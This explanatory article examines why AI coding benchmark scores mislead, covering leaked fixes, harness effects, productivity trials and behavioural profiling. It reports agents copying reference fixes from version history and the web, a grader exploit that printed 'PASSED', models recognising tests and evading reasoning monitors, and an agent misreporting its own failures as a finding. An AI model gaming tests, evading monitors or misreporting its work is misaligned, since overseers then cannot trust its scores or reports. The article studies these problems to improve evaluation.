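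Agents can also look up answers during the test. The SWE-Bench Pro containers held each project's full version history, including the commit (a saved set of changes) that fixed the bug. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix from this history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Such runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved the fix this way.

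More answers leaked through the web than through version history. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit at Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models. The audit used a model to review 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. In 57% of them, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file online and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history. The agent had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

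Jain reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, even though Datacurve had found it reading the history. The amount of copying therefore seems to depend a lot on the setup. Jain also found that telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts.

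The 14-point fall is much smaller than the share of copied answers. Opus 4.8 used retrieved fixes on about 400 of the tasks it passed, but it solved only about 100 fewer tasks without access to them, so it could apparently have done most of that work itself. Dan and colleagues found something similar with a frontier model that copied published fixes on 351 solved tasks. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them.

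Developers can also teach this habit by accident. At the AI company Poolside, a model's SWE-Bench Pro score rose by about 20% over a weekend during training, while its other scores showed no similar gain. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traces this to version history left in the test containers. Deleting the history doesn't always help. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models also recovered answers from leftover build files and second copies of the source code.

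Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* is a set of three benchmarks for answering questions about code, writing tests and restructuring code. In July 2026, Scale changed the data after it saw Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 searching for the original fixes online, in the version history and in installed packages.

Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, went further and replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Datacurve's new benchmark, in its ranking of coding agents in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 to 76 points in the ranking, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 73 and one point behind Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.

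Models may rank differently on DeepSWE partly because strict tests lowered every model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, while copied answers offset the loss for only some models. But DeepSWE's tasks are also much larger, with reference solutions that add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, so the difference in ranking can't be attributed to copying alone.

### Practice on the format

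A model can improve at a benchmark by practising on similar tasks, without seeing any of the benchmark's answers. Whether it also becomes a better programmer depends on how much of the improvement carries over to other work. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues tested this at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026).

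Shibaev and colleagues took seven publicly available models that other groups had made by further training existing models on trajectories of agents fixing GitHub issues. The starting models were three versions of Qwen, a Chinese family of open models, with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Because so much of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, they wrote three other kinds of task from Django's code. In *generation*, the model writes the body of a function from its description. In *completion*, it finishes a half-written function. In *repair*, it restores a damaged function, given the file and an error report. JetBrains' *The Benchmark Meaning Gap* explains that a model that has really become better at working with such projects should also do better on these tasks.

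The fourth comparison was LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming puzzles. The table shows how far each model moved from its starting model, in percentage points:

| Model after extra training | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
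| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to the benchmark) | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Outside SWE-bench, 18 of the 28 results got worse and 10 got better. The paper treats this as an absence of transfer. That is fair overall, but generation improved slightly in six of the seven models, and repair, the task most like fixing a bug, got worse in six.

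Shibaev and colleagues also trained two of the Qwen models on 3,180 examples of one Django task at a time. All six resulting models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but 13 of their 18 scores on the other Django tasks and LiveCodeBench fell.

The study has important limits. The new tasks gave each model a single attempt without a harness, although the seven public models had been trained to work in a loop with tools. SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM sometimes failed because their answers weren't in the required format. Each result also comes from one run, so changes of two or three points mean little. The models are small and had narrow extra training, and Shibaev and colleagues accept that leading models have improved across many kinds of coding. Their results are a good reason to distrust a small model advertised on its SWE-bench score, but weak evidence about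 the latest Claude or GPT.

There is a comparison with current models, though it isn't about code in particular. GDPval is a public benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and Mercor has extended it with newly written ones:

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extension | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
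| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Scores may have fallen because the new tasks are harder, so the drop doesn't prove that developers had trained for the public ones. But harder tasks alone don't obviously explain why Fable 5 moved from last place to first. The other four models were within two points of one another on the public tasks, so their order there meant little.

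### What newer, private and refreshed tasks can fix

Tests that reject correct work are largely a fault of old, public tasks, and better tasks are already available. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the tasks an audit had flagged. Where a description left out something the tests checked, an engineer added it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, then had to solve the task from the new description alone. If the tests were at fault, Dan and colleagues usually discarded the task.

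They also closed off the easy ways to cheat. The agent can now connect only to the server that runs the model, and the grader applies its patch to a fresh copy of the project. The old grader ran in the container that the agent had just used, so a script that replaced Python with a program that printed "PASSED" got full marks without fixing anything.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in V2. No model could score that high if many tests still rejected correct work. However, six of the 11 systems tested score above 95%, which leaves little room to tell the best ones apart. Dan and colleagues offer a harder subset to separate them, but it has only 51 tasks, so a single task changes a system's score by about two percentage points.

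When Rajan attacked the repaired benchmark, 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a wrong patch. V2 also keeps the original human fixes, and a model that memorized one in training can still use it without internet access.

Newly written tasks avoid that problem, at least at first. DeepSWE has 113 of them, from 91 open-source projects, and its containers don't include the projects' later history. In Datacurve's own audit, the benchmark's tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of patches and wrongly rejected 1.1%. Rajan could still get wrong patches past the tests on 9 of 112 tasks. Agents that weren't trying to cheat rarely got wrong patches through. A model judge found 12 among the 1,344 patches that had passed.

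Keeping tasks private hides their wording and tests, but the fix may still be online if the task comes from a real project. For FrontierCode, Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* lets agents use the internet but scores an attempt zero if a scanner or model judge finds that the agent looked up the original solution. FrontierCode replaced DeepSWE in the ranking in October 2026, after DeepSWE had lasted about four months. Frequent replacement limits leaks but makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's.

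New tasks help least when models have practised the benchmark's format. If a new benchmark still supplies a repository, a request and hidden tests, a model trained on that format keeps its advantage. Shibaev and colleagues recommend testing several kinds of programming work instead, though such a benchmark takes more effort to build and maintain.

Even a sound task can produce unusual behaviour if its instructions are odd. Datacurve found that two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, added tests of their own and ran them in over 80% of their DeepSWE runs, although nobody had told them to. On SWE-Bench Pro, they did so in 28% and 18% of runs respectively. SWE-Bench Pro's standard prompt told agents not to modify any tests, and Datacurve thinks the models took this as a reason not to write any.

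## How real use differs from the test

Even a benchmark with none of these faults tests a model in one setup, under one set of limits, on carefully prepared tasks. People who use the model at work have different setups and make much messier requests.

### The same model in a different setup

Recent results from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning rather than coding, show how much the setup matters. The test is a collection of small games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both results from ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in the standard setup,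 according to another of his posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Fable therefore scored higher than Astra in the one setup they shared, though comparing its 79% with Astra's 100% would suggest the opposite.

Both of Astra's scores are valid. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, and the adapted one better shows what Astra can do in software built around it. A company that connects Astra to its own tools can't rely on either score to predict how the model will perform there.

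In coding, the harness has a smaller effect, but it is still larger than the usual gap between leading models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes an analysis by Epoch AI, which ran the same models on SWE-bench Verified with different harnesses. GPT-5's score varied by up to 11 percentage points, and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Epoch concluded that the harness affected the overall result more than any other choice in the setup.

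Changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models. ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, gives agents personal errands that involve emails, calendars, receipts and chats. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Switching models usually made more difference than switching harnesses, but the harness mattered more for the more powerful models, so the problem may persist as models improve. One plausible reason is that companies train their models to work in their own harness, though ShellBench didn't test this. The harness also changes how an agent works, including how often it runs tests.

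The performance of an open-weight model also depends on the provider, because many companies rent out access to the same model and some run it badly. Epoch tested GLM-4.6 through 15 providers on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It scored about 80% through the best providers and less than 40% through the worst. Some providers cut answers short, allowed fewer tokens than they advertised or passed on the wrong settings. These problems tended to be worse for newer models, so the result of a test in the week of a model's release may depend more on the provider than on the model.

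The computer an agent works on also affects its score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and varied only the memory and processing power available to the agent. The score was 6 points higher with no limits than with the tightest ones.

Raising the limits to about three times the recommended resources mainly reduced crashes. The share of runs that failed for technical reasons fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed, presumably because many of those runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points because agents could use methods that had previously needed too many resources. On one statistics task, some agents began by installing several large data-science libraries. Under tight limits, they ran out of memory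 before writing any code, while agents that wrote the calculation with Python's built-in functions did fine. When designers set a benchmark's memory limit, they therefore choose, perhaps without realising it, whether to favour economical agents with a tight limit or agents that use whatever is available with a generous one.

On SWE-bench tasks, which need less memory, Anthropic found a difference of only about 1.5 points. It advises readers to distrust gaps under 3 points between models unless they know the setups match.

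Time limits can have a similar effect. When a model's servers are busy, each reply takes longer, so the agent completes fewer steps before the time limit. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day and suspected that slow replies were the cause, but it hadn't measured the effect properly. Scores can also leave out tasks. OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores for two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, cover only 477 of the 500 tasks because the company couldn't get the other 23 to work on its systems. Each model's score on all 500 could fall anywhere within a 4.6-point range, depending on how many of those 23 it would have solved.

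Most everyday use has no fixed time limit, and the user can step in when something goes wrong. But the user's computer may lack a package, a password or enough memory, and nobody has checked beforehand that the job can be done there.

### Requests that leave things out

Filling in the missing requirements made SWE-Bench Pro more accurate but also less like ordinary work, where a request is often one sentence long. The person who writes it knows things that often aren't written down, such as which customers depend on the old behaviour, why a colleague rejected the obvious solution last year, and which parts of the code nobody should touch.

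Journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that tasks at work also depend on other tasks and other people. He adds that it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is any good. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, found that the tasks in three benchmarks of paid professional work, including GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, are too self-contained to show that a model could take over a whole job. They still expect models that improve on these benchmarks to become more useful.

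A benchmark can include vague requests, as FrontierCode does with its short prompts, but someone has to decide in advance which interpretations count as correct. In real work, an agent can ask what the user meant, and the user can realise from a first version that they wanted something else.

Some requirements are written down somewhere other than the request. In 79.5% of attempts at one ShellBench task, agents overlooked that someone had to pick up a child from school. Similarly, a programmer might have left a comment in another file to warn that an old phone app still relies on the function the agent is changing.

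High intelligence doesn't seem to guarantee much skill at this. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and prone to expanding the job. Most of the user feedback that Mowshowitz collected was negative, though it wasn't a random sample, and people with complaints may be more likely to post. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said at the launch that the company had more work to do to make its models nice to work with.

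### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to measure this more carefully by giving models the work of its own staff. The idea began with a small experiment in February 2026, described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three recent tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get a usable result.

The coding job was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. Claude Code had access to the research paper and the original page. It quickly produced a good-looking page with working controls, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's, and a feature for comparing scenarios was missing. Someone glancing at the page would not have noticed the wrong numbers. The other two jobs, writing an article and publishing one, also failed. The article was still faulty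 after about 40 comments from Ho, and the publishing agent made up footnotes.

In October, Epoch extended the experiment to six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

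Staff then graded the work by hand against a *rubric*, a list of what they would expect from a colleague's work. A score of 100% meant that Epoch would be happy to hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%.

Epoch would have rejected every one of the tasks behind the 65% figure, or sent it back for changes, if an employee had handed it in. The figure therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tasks were done, or that the model is two-thirds of the way to automating them. The criteria that a model meets may also be the easy ones. To complete the remaining third, someone first has to find the mistakes, which means checking the parts that are right as well.

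Some simple arithmetic shows how a decent average can go with almost no finished work. If a task has $k$ criteria, and a model meets each one independently with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{all criteria met}) = q^k$$

With ten criteria, the model meets all of them about 1% of the time at $q = 0.65$, 14% at $q = 0.82$, and only 60% at $q = 0.95$. Real mistakes tend to occur together, so the true figures would usually be higher, but the same pattern appears in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of office projects spread over thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Stronger models satisfied the obvious requirements but missed details that they could have found only by combining several sources.

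The most instructive failure in Epoch's October test came from a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

An automatic grader could easily miss this mistake, because the code ran and the 22% was presumably a correct count. A researcher would have been suspicious of so many empty answers and looked at a few before writing anything. Benchmarks have the same fault when their setup prevents a model from finishing, except that here the AI model was running the test.

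In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart crammed with information, whereas Epoch's designer had made a simple one. The best models generally did well on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, but did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. Open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined work.

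Epoch's scores have their own bias. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right in one try, and it has partly automated that step. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, the average score will understate how much of the job models can do. Most of the tasks also aren't programming, and the scores reflect one organisation's standards.

The November test covered newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to review their own drafts is unlikely to fix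 these weaknesses.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, which makes 82%. Yet the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. The index hadn't predicted October's result either:

| Model | Capabilities Index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
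| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly tied | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Roughly tied | 82% |

Part of the explanation is in how the index works. It builds on a method that Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method assumes that model $m$'s score on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Each model has only one $C_m$ for everything. A model that is brilliant at mathematics and mediocre at programming can therefore get the same value as one that is good at both.

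The October generation shows this happening. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits up an earlier version of the index. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. The pattern may have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first overall on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, made by the research firm SemiAnalysis, but calls it bad at software engineering.

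The index also consists of benchmark results, and most benchmarks use tasks that a computer can grade. If Fable 5.2 is better mainly at judging what a reader needs, that advantage will hardly affect its score. Mowshowitz's impression of Astra fits this explanation, but neither Mowshowitz nor Epoch has shown how much of the 17 points comes from judgement and how much from Astra's weaker programming.

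Chance could account for some of the 17-point gap, since 11 tasks with one attempt each is a small sample. If the tasks count equally, the averages move 9 points apart when one model fully succeeds at a task and the other completely fails it. Luck on one task therefore can't explain the whole gap, but moderate luck on several could explain a good part of it.

### Code that must be changed again

Most coding benchmarks also stop too early. The agent submits a patch, the tests run, and nobody builds on that code again. The next task starts from clean code written by people. In a real project, each change builds on the last one, so an agent that works on the same program for months will have to work with the results of its own earlier decisions.

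Orlanski and colleagues (2026) built *SlopCodeBench* to measure what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own code. It has 20 programming problems, divided into 93 stages. After the first stage of each problem, the agent gets new requirements at every stage and has to add to the program it has already written. The requirements specify the program's external behaviour but leave its internal structure to the agent, so a poor structure at the first stage can cause trouble at later ones.

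In a made-up example, the first stage requires a program that adds up expenses from a spreadsheet file. The second adds foreign currencies, the third adds a new file format, and the fourth adds spending limits for each department. An agent could write separate functions for reading files, converting currencies and checking limits, or it could put everything in one long function and add more `if` statements at each stage. Both versions may pass the tests at stage one, and the long function is quicker to write.

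SlopCodeBench tracks two measures of quality alongside the tests. *Verbosity* is the share of the code that is unnecessary or copied. If $R$ is the set of redundant lines, $D$ the set of duplicated lines and $L$ the total number of lines, then

$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{|R \cup D|}{L}$$

*Structural erosion* is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function $f$ has a "mass" $m(f)$, which grows with the number of separate paths through the function and with its length. If $H$ is the set of functions above a fixed limit of complexity, then

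$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f \in H} m(f)}{\sum_{f} m(f)}$$

Suppose the expense program has ten simple functions with a mass of 10 each and one complicated function with a mass of 100. Its erosion is 100/200, or 50%. If the agent adds the next feature to the complicated function and raises its mass to 150, erosion rises to 60%. If it writes five new simple functions with a mass of 10 each, erosion falls to 40%. The program has the same total mass in both cases, but in the first, anyone who changes it later has to understand a larger complicated function.

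Orlanski and colleagues tested 11 models, and none solved any problem from beginning to end. The best one passed 17.2% of the stages. Erosion increased in 80% of the trajectories, and verbosity in 89.8%.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 48 open-source Python projects and followed 20 of them over time. The agents' code was 2.2 times as verbose as the human code and markedly more eroded. The quality of the human code in those 20 projects stayed about level, while the agents' code got worse with each stage. Prompts that asked for better code improved the first version but didn't stop the decline.

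The comparison with human code probably favours people. Those open-source projects had survived and had maintainers who reviewed and cleaned up the code, while the agents worked alone without feedback. People who had to extend a program in a hurry without review might produce a similar mess. The measures also depend on fixed rules about what counts as redundant or complicated, and some long functions are easy to read. The models date from early 2026 or before, so the 17.2% is weak evidence about the best current ones. Even so, the study measures the combined effect of many small compromises, which a benchmark of separate patches can't do because the effect appears only when somebody has to build on the code.

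### Experienced developers with and without AI

Randomised trials avoid many of these problems, because people do their normal work and researchers compare the results with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025. The tools from that time are long out of date, but the trial still shows how much people's impressions can differ from measurements.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

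Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased that time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had reduced their time by 20%.

Benchmarks at the time suggested that these models could do a fair amount of programming alone. But the developers knew their projects extremely well, so they needed little help, and the models lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge. The developers also had to read, correct or throw away much of what the models wrote. People working on unfamiliar code might have got a better result with the same tools.

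METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, AI now seemed to reduce the time they took by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

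By then, the design had stopped working properly. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks on which AI helps most, so the results likely understate the benefit. METR thinks AI was helping developers more than a year earlier, but it considers these data weak evidence of how much more.

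OpenAI has more recent figures on its own researchers' work, though they don't come from a randomised trial. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, agents completed without human intervention 46% of the assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

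Benchmark results had suggested much higher completion rates. Timothy B. Lee reports METR's estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could complete about half of those that take six. A few months later, OpenAI's agents were completing less than a quarter of much shorter tasks in the company's own work.

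METR's estimates are very uncertain at this level (the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours), and an hour of work at OpenAI may not be comparable to an hour of a benchmark task. But uncertainty alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to grade them, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. The first claim is convincing, but the second depends on which forecast one uses, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour assignments still doubled in seven months.

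The kind of work mattered as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored the training of a model, but in only 25% when they wrote software for running finished models. A team that mostly does one kind of work could not see this difference in an overall average. Some assignments that looked complete contained mistakes that took people a lot of work to correct.

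### When a model recognises a test

Models don't always behave the same way when they are being tested as when they aren't, though all of these comparisons assume they do. Models sometimes recognise a test, for example because the company in the scenario seems invented or the files are suspiciously tidy. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and they often discover it because the model mentions it in its written reasoning.

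Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The finding comes from the system card, the document on testing and safety released with the model. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The combination is a problem because written reasoning is one of the main ways to tell whether a model has recognised a test. Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without mentioning it, and expects future versions to do so all the time unless OpenAI changes course. These claims go further than the system card, which reports only an increase in signs of awareness.

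There is some evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reports suppressing internal patterns connected with recognising tests. Some kinds of bad behaviour then became more common, which suggests that the model had behaved better partly because it suspected a test. Recognition doesn't always have to matter, since a model could notice that a task is artificial and still fix the bug exactly as it would have otherwise.

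The effect on a measurement is easy to write down. Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let $b_1$ be how often it shows some habit when it does, and $b_0$ how often when it doesn't. Then the test measures

$$b_{\text{test}} = r\,b_1 + (1 - r)\,b_0$$

If the model never mistakes real work for a test, its everyday rate is $b_0$, and the measured rate differs from it by $r(b_1 - b_0)$. Suppose an agent runs the project's full tests in 90% of the runs it recognises as evaluations ($b_1$) and in 60% of the others ($b_0$). If it recognises half of the evaluation runs ($r$), the measured rate is 75%, which is 15 points above its everyday rate. More runs would reduce the random error in the measurement but not this bias.

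Suppose the next version has the same habits but recognises 90% of the tests. Its measured rate rises to 87%, so it looks 12 points more careful even though its behaviour in everyday work hasn't changed. Comparing versions is therefore risky whenever one is better at recognising tests.

A coding benchmark is easy to recognise. It often has a well-known project, a single bug report and a container without internet access, and no user ever replies. A model that recognises a test can easily run more checks, stay closer to the request and admit failure more often than it would in real use. This probably affects solve rates less than measures of style, since the goal is to fix the bug in either case.

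More realistic tasks help benchmarks reflect everyday use, especially tasks that come from real requests and keep the stray files and half-finished changes found in people's projects. The best check is to compare the results with records of the agent's work in ordinary use, with users' consent. If an agent ran the tests in 90% of benchmark runs but only 60% of similar jobs for real users, the benchmark figure would be a poor guide to everyday work, although the difference could also come from the harness or the users' instructions.

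## Building a behavioural profile from an agent's actions

A *behavioural profile* is a set of measurements of what one agent stack does, averaged over many runs and kept separate from whether those runs succeeded. For example, a profile might record that an agent runs the tests in 90% of its runs. This requires defining "running the tests" and counting it the same way for every agent.

Let $x_{k,i,r}$ be the value of measure $k$ (for example, the number of test commands) in run $r$ of task $i$. If the stack attempts $N$ tasks and makes $R_i$ runs of task $i$, its profile has the entry

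$$b_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{R_i}\sum_{r=1}^{R_i} x_{k,i,r}\right)$$

for each measure. Averaging within each task first gives every task the same weight, even if the agent attempted some tasks more often than others. A single run isn't enough, because it mostly reflects the task. Ten searches in one run may only mean that the bug was hard to find.

The profile describes the model and harness together, because the harness's tools, instructions and limits also shape how the agent works. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, wrote new tests far less often under SWE-Bench Pro's prompt than on DeepSWE, so it would be wrong to attribute either habit to the model alone.

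A profile also describes an agent's actions, not its motives. Badertdinov and Golubev use only the model's commands and their results, and ignore its written reasoning. These records can show that one agent opens twice as many files as another before its first edit, but not that it is more careful, because a lost agent also opens a lot of files.

### From raw commands to six measures

Badertdinov and Golubev used 143,209 trajectories from 125 agent stacks, built on 117 models. The trajectories come from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that draws its tasks from recent GitHub activity. Most cover 860 Python tasks from 413 projects, and the rest cover 111 tasks in five programming languages.

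Different harnesses record the same action in different ways. One agent may open a file with a special reading tool, while another types `sed -n '1,100p' gridspec.py`, which prints the first 100 lines. A count of tool names would treat these as different habits. Badertdinov and Golubev therefore wrote a parser, a program that uses fixed rules to put each command into one of ten categories:

- exploring the project's folders
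- searching the code
- reading a file
- changing a file
- running tests with a recognised test framework
- reviewing changes, for example with `git diff`
- installing packages or building the program
- other operations
- commands that do nothing to the project
- unknown commands.

The parser also records whether a file holds tests or ordinary code, whether a change creates, edits or deletes something, and whether a read opens a file or scrolls further through it. From these labels it computes six measures for each run:

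| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Operational actions | Every tool call the agent attempts, including malformed ones, except the final submission |
| Exploration share | Exploring, searching and reading, as a share of the actions that the parser could classify |
| Non-test writes | Changes to files other than tests, if no error followed |
| Test invocations | Uses of a recognised test framework |
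| Repeated failures | Failed commands that repeat the failed command immediately before them |
| Unproductive tail | Actions after the last non-test write or passing test |

The last two are easier to understand from examples. In the sequence that Badertdinov and Golubev use to explain repeated failures, an agent runs two commands, A and B:

| Step | Command | Result | Repeated failures so far |
|---|---|---|---|
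| 1 | A | Fails | 0 |
| 2 | A | Fails | 1 |
| 3 | B | Fails | 1 |
| 4 | A | Succeeds | 1 |
| 5 | A | Fails | 1 |

Command A fails three times, but the total is 1 because only step 2 repeats a failure from the step before. Step 3 is a different command, and step 4 succeeds, so the failure at step 5 starts a new series. This rule avoids penalising an agent for returning to a command after changing something, but it misses an agent that alternates between two failing commands. The sequence A, B, A, B scores zero even if every step fails and the agent is clearly stuck.

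For the unproductive tail, suppose an agent reads a file, edits it, runs a test that fails, reads some more, runs a test that passes, reads one more file and submits. The passing test is its last productive action. Only one read comes between that test and the submission, so the tail is 1. If the agent had submitted without running the second test, its last productive action would have been the edit, and the tail would have been the failed test and any reading after it.

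The tail of "unproductive" actions can include some that many programmers would call good practice, such as reviewing changes with `git diff` after the last passing test. If an agent neither changes ordinary code nor passes a test, the tail covers its entire run.

### How accurate the labels are

To check the parser, Badertdinov and Golubev had six language models label 500 actions from runs that they hadn't used to develop the rules. They accepted a label as the reference if at least five of the six models agreed on it. The parser matched the reference this often:

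| Parser's decision | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether a read opens a file or continues through it | 96.6% |
| Main category of the action | 82.4% |
| Whether the file holds tests or ordinary code | 77.0% |
| Whether a change creates, edits or deletes | 68.8% |

The sample includes many rare and ambiguous commands by design, so the parser may do better on ordinary ones. But the lower figures make the count of non-test writes less reliable, because that count depends on the parser correctly identifying what kind of file the agent changed. Badertdinov and Golubev treat the measure as a rough indicator.

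Parsing errors may affect some agents more than others. Under the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its recognised edits through short Python scripts, compared with about 8% for Claude Opus 5. A fixed rule probably misses the name of the changed file more often in a script than in a call to an editing tool. A difference in non-test writes between these two models could therefore come partly from the parser.

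No person checked the labels, and the six models could share the same mistakes. The audit also looked at actions one at a time, so it didn't test the counts of repeated failures and unproductive tails, which depend on several labels in a row.

### Agents with equal scores compared

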